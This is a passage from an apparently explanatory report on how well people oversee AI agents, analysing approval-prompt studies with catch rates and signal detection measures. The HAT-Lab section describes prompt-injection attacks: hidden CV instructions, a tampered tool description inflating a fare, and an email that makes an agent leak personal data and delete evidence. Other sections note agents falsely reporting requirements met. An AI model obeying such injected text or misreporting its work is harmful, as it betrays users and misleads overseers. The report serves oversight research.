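Anthropic reports that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The company describes this as people doing worse as sessions got longer. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and can't show whether any one person got worse.

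Comparing the early and late groups would be fair if the researchers had randomised the position of the command, because the groups would then be alike on average. Anthropic says only that the swap happened partway through each session. Without randomisation, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to fatigue. Testers who approve everything quickly will reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than testers who read each one, and some careful testers may never reach it.

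Suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 4%, however long they have been working. If 80% of the people who saw the command early were careful, the early catch rate would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%. If only 5% of those who saw it after 50 prompts were careful, the late rate would be 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8%. These rates almost exactly match the reported figures, even though no individual tester's refusal rate fell. The mix of testers would have to differ greatly between the early and late groups to explain the whole fall, so some real decline seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic does not report how many people were in each group.

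A better design would randomly choose in advance where the dangerous command appears and give every tester a session long enough to reach it, say at least 80 prompts. Even then, if testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in the session, they could have been tired, in the habit of clicking "Allow", or more trusting of the agent after 50 harmless prompts. In the browser game, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and then more towards the end, but by then they were also running out of time.

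Anthropic used the experiment to support making auto mode the default, and published the results in the post announcing that change, alongside results from attack tests and records of real use. A company testing its own product may unintentionally choose commands that its classifier handles well. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias of this kind to reverse, but other researchers could test the result much more easily if they had the commands, the labels and the position of each planted prompt.

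### Asking people afterwards what they noticed

An agent can also cause harm through its finished work, without showing a suspicious prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are You Sure?* using HAT-Lab, a platform where people do office tasks with help from agents that an attacker has manipulated. The 303 participants each completed three of nine scenarios in sessions of about 40 minutes. They had ordinary goals, such as picking the best job candidate, and a short tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the task.

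The attacks varied widely in how visible they were. In the hiring scenario, one candidate's CV contained invisible instructions for the agent to exaggerate that person's qualifications. In a travel scenario, a tampered description of a booking tool made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare. In another, an attacker's email made the agent send out personal information and then delete the evidence. The mildest attack made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. Li and colleagues first ran each attack ten times on GPT-4o, the model they used, and 98.9% of the runs succeeded, so nearly every participant should have faced a working attack. Each session was separate, and participants received a full debriefing at the end.

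Li and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every response, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. The rates of noticing were 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. In the notice group, 2.7% of answers correctly described the attack, compared with 17.2% in the alert group.

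The paper contains two different sets of group sizes. In the description of the design, the groups have 101, 103 and 99 people, which the researchers call balanced. In two results tables, they have 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but only the second fits the reported overall rate of 14.1%. The first would give 17.8%. The second set also fits the individual percentages better, since no whole number of people out of 103 rounds to 20.0%.

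If the groups really had 183, 60 and 60 people, the researchers almost certainly did not assign people at random with an equal chance of joining each group. They may have deliberately placed more people in the notice group, or recruited some of that group at a different time. If they recruited some at a different time, part of the difference between 8.6% and 25.0% could come from differences between the participants.

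The headline figure has a second problem. Li and colleagues describe it as the share of participants who perceived an attack, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%. Each person did three tasks, which makes 549 task sessions, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The other two rates fit 36 and 45 out of 180 sessions, so the figures appear to be shares of task sessions. Another table in the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. It would be more accurate to say that people noticed something in about one task in seven, and that more than a quarter of them noticed something at least once.

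Li and colleagues also report what they call the "Expert's Paradox": people with advanced technical skills noticed attacks less often than other users. In the notice group, the experts noticed attacks in 6.8% of task sessions (about 14 of 207), and other users did in 9.6% (about 33 of 342). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers gave the programming and medical scenarios to people with relevant backgrounds, so the experts often faced different attacks.

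The alert helped much more in some scenarios than in others. The share of people who noticed the harmful action rose from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues suggest that interrupting people helps when the output is easy to check. That is plausible, since an odd spelling is easy to see, while finding the extra $10 requires looking up the fare. But if the alert group had 60 people, each scenario had only about 20, and 15% would be three people.

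Every task in HAT-Lab contained an attack, so the study has no equivalent of a false refusal rate. Some people will answer "Unsure" about good work, particularly when a researcher asks whether it was unusual. The alert makes this worse because participants may say they noticed something when they noticed only the alert. A group that used unmanipulated agents, with alerts on some of their outputs, would show how many such responses to subtract from the results.

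The timing of the question could also have affected the answers. Li and colleagues say they asked it after all three tasks, by which time participants may have forgotten a small oddity in the first. However, each scenario has its own questionnaire, and the printed example explains how the attack worked after asking the question. If participants filled one in after each task, they would have started the next task knowing that the agents were not trustworthy.

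### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are website designs meant to manipulate users, such as pre-ticked consent boxes, false countdowns or wording that is easy to misread. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether people avoid them more often when an agent does the clicking. They built 16 shopping, social media and video streaming websites, each with one dark pattern, and recorded OpenAI's Operator, an agent that operates a web browser, doing a task on each.

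Each of the 22 participants did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. This within-subjects design stops a few unusually careful people from making one condition look better than the other. The order of tasks and conditions followed a Latin square, which spreads them across early and late positions so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions about equally. Participants did not know the study was about dark patterns. They could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

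On average across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight improved the results in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows higher avoidance in ten, no difference in four and lower avoidance in two. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so one person changes a task's figure by about nine percentage points, and the overall improvement is more convincing than any single comparison.

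Much of the improvement under oversight may be due to the agent. In an earlier test without human oversight, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user on the other five. For the 11, the average avoidance rate was 90% when people worked alone and 98% when they watched Operator, but a person could reach 98% just by letting the recording play. The five designs where Operator stopped to ask are much closer to an approval prompt. On those, people avoided 33% alone and 54% while overseeing the agent. The most successful case was the pre-selected setting, where avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. Avoidance fell from 40.0% to 25.0% when the website misled people into thinking they had to create an account.

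Participants also avoided some manipulations by giving up on the task. According to Tang and colleagues, they often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping protects the user from the dark pattern but leaves the shopping undone. All 16 websites contained a manipulation, so the study couldn't measure how often people would have stopped the agent on an honest website. Adding honest copies of the same sites, as harmless twins, would make that possible.

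Watching the agent did not make people more aware of the manipulation. They reported not noticing it in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. The difference could be due to chance, but several participants gave a possible reason for it. They looked only at the product the agent had picked and never saw the misleading claims about the others. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, which left them less attention for the website.

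### Refusing, noticing and avoiding harm

These experiments count different things as a catch. Anthropic counted refusals, Li and colleagues counted reports of noticing something, and Tang and colleagues counted harm avoided. The table applies each standard to possible responses to the public link in the folder example:

| What the user does | Refused? | Noticed? | Avoided harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
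| Refuses because they never share folders | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finds the link odd but clicks "Allow" | No | Yes | No |
| Clicks "Allow", then turns off the link before anyone uses it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks "Allow", but the employer's settings block public links | No | No | Yes |

The 13.6% from the experiment with testers and the 8.6% from HAT-Lab are therefore less comparable than they look. Testers had to reject one clearly dangerous command when it appeared, whereas HAT-Lab participants counted as having noticed an attack even if they approved everything and only remembered an odd word later. However, some HAT-Lab attacks left almost nothing to see, and participants got no prompt to decide about them.

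Avoidance is the most useful standard for judging whether an agent and its user are safe together, because a payroll leak counts as avoided no matter who stopped it. For the same reason, it is the least useful standard for finding out what the user understood. Tang and colleagues measured both avoidance and noticing, and only avoidance improved when people watched the agent.

HAT-Lab came closest of these studies to testing comprehension, by asking participants to describe what had seemed wrong. But it counted an attack as identified only if the participant described how it worked, which was an unhelpfully strict standard. A traveller who realises that the agent has quoted $10 too much understands the effect, and can book the cheaper ride, without knowing that somebody tampered with a tool description. In the folder example, the useful answer would be "Strangers could open the payroll", whether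 or not the user can say why the agent proposed the link.

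## How should approvals and refusals be scored?

A person who refuses every proposed action has a catch rate of 100%. The browser game from the previous section originally rewarded this strategy. In *Continue?*, the Hacker News thread where the developer, Wirbelwind, announced the game, a player reported that denying every request as fast as possible earned a perfect score for requests processed and a "security-conscious" badge. Wirbelwind then made the strategy less rewarding. Approving every prompt is just as easy and guarantees a false refusal rate of zero. According to scalex.dev, 7% of players did this.

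### Two kinds of error

Participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues made 240 decisions with an ordinary approval prompt, and half of the proposed actions were harmful:

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 54 | 66 | 120 |
| Harmless action | 10 | 110 | 120 |

The catch rate, H, is 54/120, or 45.0%. The false refusal rate, F, is 10/120, or 8.3%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so adding more harmless actions to the study wouldn't change what either one measures. The share of correct decisions, here 164/240 or 68.3%, depends on the mix of harmful and harmless actions. These participants were correct more often on harmless actions than on harmful ones, so a study with a smaller share of harmful actions would have given them a higher score for the same behaviour.

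### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a new prompt raises the catch rate from 50% to 84% and the false refusal rate from 2% to 16%. Users may have become better at recognising harm, or they may just have become more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, separates the two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) mentions later uses in medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection.

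The theory assumes that each action gives the user some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful actions seem more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary, so some harmless actions look worse than some harmful ones. The user refuses whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that harmful and harmless actions make, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point halfway between those averages. Two formulas give both numbers:

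d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the user refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often. A positive c means the user leans towards approving, and a negative c towards refusing.

Here are three imaginary reviewers who are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones:

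| Reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Correct, if half are harmful | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50.0% | 2.3% | 73.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Balanced | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2 | 0 |
| Wary | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 2 | −1 |

The new prompt in the example above would therefore have turned trusting reviewers into balanced ones without improving their ability to recognise harm. Subtracting the false refusal rate from the catch rate does not solve the problem, because it gives the balanced reviewer 68 points and the other two 48, although all three have the same sensitivity.

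The distinction affects what a designer should fix. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the criterion. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults. Either change could explain the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, and only refusals of harmless prompts could help show which one did.

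### Four versions of an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. They do not report whether the assignment was random. After two practice trials, each volunteer made 12 decisions, in a session of about 20 minutes. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the agent took up to 12 steps.

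The interfaces included the plain prompt and the log of earlier steps from the first section. A third interface added only the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient, to the plain prompt. The consequence display contained the same facts as the log, but organised them around what the action would do. In the invoice example, participants read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The display highlighted the logged steps behind this statement, but participants had to judge for themselves whether sending the file broke the user's restriction.

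| Interface | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

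Hossain and colleagues do not report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from their pooled counts. For the plain prompt, z(0.450) is −0.126 and z(0.083) is −1.383, so d′ is 1.26 and c is 0.75. With the consequence display, participants refused 91 of 120 harmful actions and 17 of 120 harmless ones. The z values are 0.701 and −1.073, so d′ is 1.77 and c is 0.19.

People who used the consequence display were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones and readier to refuse. They caught 76% of harmful actions and wrongly refused 14% of harmless ones. Their greater readiness to refuse contributed more to the higher catch rate. If only the criterion had changed, from 0.75 to 0.19, the formulas predict that they would have caught 67% of harmful actions and wrongly refused 21% of harmless ones. If only sensitivity had improved, they would have caught 55% and wrongly refused 5%. Whether a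 criterion of 0.19 is better than one of 0.75 depends on how serious each kind of error is and how rare harmful actions are.

A d′ score can be converted into how often people would pick out the harmful action if they saw it side by side with a harmless one. If the theory's assumptions hold, people with the plain prompt, whose d′ was 1.26, would choose correctly about 81% of the time, and people with the consequence display about 90%.

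The evidence is also stronger for the change in the criterion than for the increase in d′. An approximate 95% interval for the increase in d′ runs from −0.02 to 1.06, so it just includes no improvement. The interval for the fall in c runs from 0.30 to 0.84. Both intervals are only a rough guide because they treat all the decisions as independent, although each person made 12. The comprehension scores are a separate reason to think that people understood more, since refusing more often doesn't by itself help anyone answer questions about an action.

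The consequence display has more facts than the plain prompt and arranges them better, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of either change. Adding the facts accounted for most of the drop in harmful approvals, lowering the rate from 55.0% to 32.5%. To test the arrangement alone, Hossain and colleagues compared the consequence display with the log, which has the same facts. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful actions with the display and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so the arrangement may prevent many harmful approvals or have no effect.

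The other differences between the log and the display are similarly uncertain, except for decision time. With the display, approval of harmless actions was 1.7 points lower (interval −10.9 to 7.5) and comprehension was 5.1 points higher (−4.1 to 14.8). People decided about 5 seconds faster with the display (0.1 to 11 seconds). They rated the workload about the same for both, at 43.0 for the display and 44.3 for the log on a 100-point scale, compared with 27.3 for the plain prompt. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

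The display did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files. Thirty decisions per interface are too few to be sure, but the question is worth a follow-up study, because users' memory of the earlier steps is least likely to be enough in these cases.

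### When only the criterion moves

A design change can make a reviewer refuse more often without improving the reviewer's judgment. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of language models that check another model's work. Five models saw customer reviews and then accepted or rejected an assistant's restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all the user's requirements or broke one. Chen and colleagues varied the accompanying account of how the assistant had made its choice, from none to detailed claims that it had verified every requirement.

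When the reviews did not name the restaurants they described, longer accounts left the catch rate at 99% to 100% but raised the false refusal rate from 39% to 60%. d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, indicating a stronger tendency to refuse. The share of correct decisions fell from 80% to 70%, which could easily be mistaken for a loss of ability. Naming the restaurant in each review cut the odds of a false refusal by about two thirds. Chen and colleagues did not test any people on these tasks, and people may react differently to long accounts.

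Small chance differences can change d′ a lot when a catch rate is close to 100%. With the longest accounts, the models caught all of the roughly 285 errors. Since z(100%) is infinite, Chen and colleagues used a standard correction to get a finite score. A single missed error would have reduced d′ from about 2.7 to about 2.3. The finding that sensitivity held steady is therefore less precise than it appears, although the rise in false refusals is clear.

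### Combining people who differ

Perfect scores are even more common when researchers calculate d′ for one person at a time. If everyone using the plain prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues had an 8.3% chance of wrongly refusing each harmless action, about 59% of them would refuse none of their six. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a correction that adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of actions before dividing. Someone who gets all 12 decisions right then has a catch rate of 6.5/7 and a false refusal rate of 0.5/7, which gives a d′ of 2.93, the highest anyone can score on a test this short. Someone who refuses everything gets a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.47, as they should.

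Adding everyone's decisions together largely avoids this problem but can misrepresent the individual reviewers. If the trusting and wary reviewers from the earlier table each judge the same number of actions, their combined catch rate is 73.9% and their combined false refusal rate is 26.1%. These rates give a d′ of 1.28, although each reviewer has a d′ of 2. They also give a c of 0, although one reviewer leans toward approving and the other toward refusing.

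This could affect the comparison between the plain prompt and the consequence display. If the 20 people with the plain prompt varied more in their readiness to refuse than those with the consequence display, their pooled d′ would be lower even if both groups were equally good at recognising harm. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and similar criteria. However, *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) used simulations to show that pooling is less biased than averaging individual scores when each person makes few decisions. With 12 decisions each, pooling is a reasonable choice, as long as readers take 1.26 and 1.77 as descriptions of groups.

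The formulas also assume that impressions of harmful and harmless actions both follow a normal curve with the same spread. Harmful actions may well vary more, since some are blatant and others look like routine work. In that case, d′ can change just because people become more cautious. Researchers can't test the assumption from approvals and refusals alone, but they can if they ask people to rate how likely an action is to be harmful, say from 1 to 6, and calculate H and F at every possible cut-off. Hossain and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, so their data might allow such a test.

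### Which decisions to count

A false refusal rate can describe a person alone or a person working with a program. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* shows how different the two can be. In one group, 34 participants decided on all 18 actions. In another, 44 participants used an automated reviewer. The reviewer let eight actions run and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task.

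In this group, 96.9% of the required actions went ahead, a false refusal rate of 3.1%, compared with 5.9% for people who decided on everything themselves. This difference doesn't show that the automated reviewer made participants more accurate, because participants in the automated group saw only three of the 11 required actions and refused about 11% of those. The 3.1% measures how much useful work the whole arrangement blocked, while the 11% measures how people responded to the prompts they saw. Even the 11% isn't directly comparable with the 5.9%, because the reviewer may have sent participants the required actions that looked most suspicious.

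A third group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. When asked about actions that went beyond the task, they refused 66 of 199, or 33%. This figure leaves out their firmest objections, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. If we include the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, the group stopped 97 of 245, or 40%. Both figures are well below the roughly 60% for people who decided on every action, but the researcher recruited some of the third group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

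Some responses are neither approvals nor refusals. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitoring program behind their display, which can return "unknown" when its records are incomplete. Of 120 harmful actions, it flagged 107 and returned "unknown" for six. Of 120 harmless actions, it flagged five and returned "unknown" for two. If "unknown" counts as blocking the action rather than letting it through, the catch rate rises from 89.2% to 94.2% and the false refusal rate from 4.2% to 5.8%. Similarly, when people respond to a prompt with a question, counting the question as either an approval or a refusal could make the interface that researchers prefer look better than it is.

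### The actions are a sample too

Players of the browser game made 409,000 decisions and missed roughly one threat in three. With so many plays, the choice of players can have only a small effect on that figure. But the game contained just 37 different threats, and another 37 might have given a very different result.

Two commands from the previous section show how much d′ depends on which commands a test includes. A test with only the harmful script "npm run analyze" and the harmless "rm -rf dist/" would have a catch rate of 35.3% and a false refusal rate of 45%. Its d′ would be −0.25, as if players were worse than chance. Replacing the script with the game's obviously destructive commands, which players caught 88.3% of the time, would raise d′ to 1.32 with the same players.

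Psychologists have the same problem with the words, faces and pictures they use in experiments. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny show that an analysis can be badly biased if it treats participants as a sample but ignores that the stimuli are a sample too. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), warns that this mistake produces many false positives and suggests that it explains many failures to replicate published results. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues argue that calculating a separate d′ for each person doesn't help, because comparing these scores also produces too many false positives when some items are harder than others.

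In the permission policy study, the 34 people who decided on every action refused actions that went beyond the task in 142 of 238 decisions (59.7%). Treating those decisions as independent gives a 95% interval from 53% to 66%. But the refusal rate varied by action, from 11.8% for calling the airport to 79.4% for the public post about travelling, with the other five actions between 64.7% and 67.6%. Treating the seven actions as a sample of all the actions an agent might wrongly propose widens the interval to about 40% to 80%.

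Recruiting more participants would barely narrow that wider interval. If refusal rates have a standard deviation of σ across actions, the choice of m actions alone contributes a standard error of σ/√m. Here σ is about 22 percentage points and m is 7, so this error is about 8 points however many people take part. Using 28 actions would halve it. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains how to plan the numbers of participants and stimuli together. Anthropic's results from 1,053 testers have the same limitation if the company used only a few distinct commands.

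A mixed-effects model estimates the differences between people and between actions at the same time as the effect that researchers want to measure. One version builds directly on signal detection theory:

z(Pᵢⱼ) = −c + d′xⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢxⱼ + wⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that person i refuses action j, and xⱼ is ½ for a harmful action and −½ for a harmless one. Person i's extra readiness to refuse is uᵢ, their extra sensitivity is vᵢ, and wⱼ is how much more suspicious action j looks to everyone than other actions of its kind. If all three are zero, the equation reduces to the earlier formulas for d′ and c. *Signal Detection Models*, a tutorial, explains how to fit models of this general kind to many people at once.

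The model treats u, v and w as random effects, so it estimates how widely each varies instead of fitting every person and action separately. A person who gets all 12 decisions right therefore receives a finite score, pulled somewhat toward the group's average. The uncertainty around d′ also reflects the differences between actions, so a study with only seven harmful actions can't appear more precise than it is.

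Hossain and colleagues used a closely related model to calculate the −7.9 points. It included random effects for participants and scenarios, so some scenarios could be harder than others. As they describe it, however, the model did not allow the consequence display's effect to vary between scenarios. If the effect does vary, the interval from −19.7 to 3.8 is too narrow for predicting the effect in new scenarios.

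No statistical model can correct for an unrepresentative choice of actions. The random effects describe a larger population that the actions could plausibly have come from, and 37 threats that a developer picked for a game are not a sample of the commands that agents propose at work. To estimate a catch rate for office work, researchers could collect mistakes that agents have made in that work, plant a random sample of them, and write a harmless twin for each.

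## Do decisions, test answers and confidence measure the same thing?

Decisions, test answers and confidence often gave conflicting results in several recent studies that recorded more than one of them. A user could approve a public link to the Finance folder, correctly explain that strangers will be able to open the payroll, and feel certain the choice was right. This would count as a failure in a study that recorded only the decision, but as a success in one that recorded only the explanation.

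### Confidence in code that didn't work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a "silent" defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks, and in the remaining two it contained a defect that made the checks fail. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

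This test had people review finished work, which differs from approving an action beforehand. Participants could run the code, try their own inputs and fix mistakes before handing it over, while a user facing an approval prompt has to decide before the agent acts. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people judge approval prompts, but the relationships between the measures may well hold for both tasks.

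Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, with averages of 4.12 and 4.30 in the first half of the study and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second. Between the halves, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence changed little, from 4.17 to 4.09.

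Time on task distinguished success from failure much better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that five-minute gap must be time spent fixing the defect, so the difference in how long people examined the code is probably smaller.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. These ratings were useful for comparing one person's tasks with each other. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend significantly more time or run significantly more tests than people who gave themselves low ratings. Participants gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may also have made them feel thorough.

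Eye movements were even harder to interpret. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes settled on 147 points per minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they missed it. But among the 16 people with one success and one failure, the rate was higher when they succeeded.

The most informative measure came from reading what participants typed and tested. Dissanayake and colleagues used these records to work out how far each person got towards fixing the defect. The 43 failures divide up as follows:

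| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

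A study that recorded only whether people made an extra check would classify 37 of the 43 failures as careful work. Participants made extra checks in 92% of the silent-defect tasks in the first half and 91% in the second, even though their success rate nearly doubled. They seem to have become better at choosing what to check and interpreting the results. The detailed breakdown depends on the researchers' judgment. A second researcher independently coded 24% of the data and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

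### More confidence without more accuracy

Confidence is sometimes informative, but a design change can make it less so. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a long log of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

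In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of the agent's wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which could explain some of the difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

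The third study tested a new display that added a checklist and links to the log. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the log and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of only two decisions out of 48. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the log. Their average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 out of 7.

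The paper does not list the number of decisions of each type, but its percentages and averages imply the following counts:

| Decision | Ordinary log | Average confidence | New display | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

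Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. Their accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because they accepted two more correct answers.

The new display also made confidence less useful. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a correct one, so a low rating was a reasonable signal to look again. This gap disappeared with the new display, possibly because the checklist followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its log that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement.

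These results come from so few decisions that they are a warning rather than a precise estimate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report a rise in confidence after missed errors of 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the change in time taken to reject wrong answers runs from −1.54 to 0.12 standard deviations, so there may have been no saving. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made their accuracy with the two displays more similar.

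A larger experiment found a similar mismatch between how people feel about an assistant and how carefully they check it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Two of the three responses each person saw broke a stated requirement. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. These participants were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the responses and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant did not change.

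The participants were evaluating advice, so the effect on approval prompts may differ. Still, an agent that asks "Which colleague should get the budget?" might make its user less careful with the approval prompt that follows. If so, the design that made people check less would score higher on a satisfaction survey.

### What people say they understand

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 software practitioners, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 24.3% said they partly understood it and 0.9% said they didn't. But 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. The 84 people who reported full understanding and the 72 who had doubts add up to 156, so at least 41 must have been in both groups.

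Those answers don't have to contradict each other. A programmer may understand how a coding agent works and still doubt its report that all the tests passed. Respondents have to decide for themselves what a general question about understanding covers, and few are likely to answer it with one particular proposed action in mind.

The answers about attention have a similar problem. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. So at least 24 people said they paid close attention but didn't say they read carefully. Some respondents also said they skimmed requests (33.6%) or approved them by default (20.6%).

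Self-reports are more useful when they describe a specific behavior. In the survey, 31.8% said they checked the file that a request named, and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title. In the folder example, a person who looked only at the name would see "Finance" and could miss "anyone with the link". Researchers could test which parts of a prompt people check by changing one part at a time and seeing which changes they notice.

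People's confidence in their own ability is a poor substitute for such a test. Li and colleagues found that 75.3% of participants felt sure before the HAT-Lab tasks that they could spot problems with AI, but those given the basic warning noticed something wrong in only 8.6% of task sessions.

People who truthfully say they read a command carefully may still not understand what it does, because a short command can run a hidden script, as "npm run analyze" did in the browser game. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports, of which 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects on the user's files, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

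### Tests that don't forecast decisions

A comprehension test should be more informative than a self-rating, and test scores sometimes correlate with decisions. Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, and those with higher comprehension scores also led to fewer approvals of harmful actions. These are group averages, so they don't show that the people who understood an action were the ones who refused it.

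An older experiment shows that group averages on these measures can also lead to different conclusions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied a simulated AI that judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its judgments with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

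In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation used photographs or ingredients. In the other experiment, people made the judgment themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation. When the advice was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the ingredients, a difference that did not appear in the prediction test.

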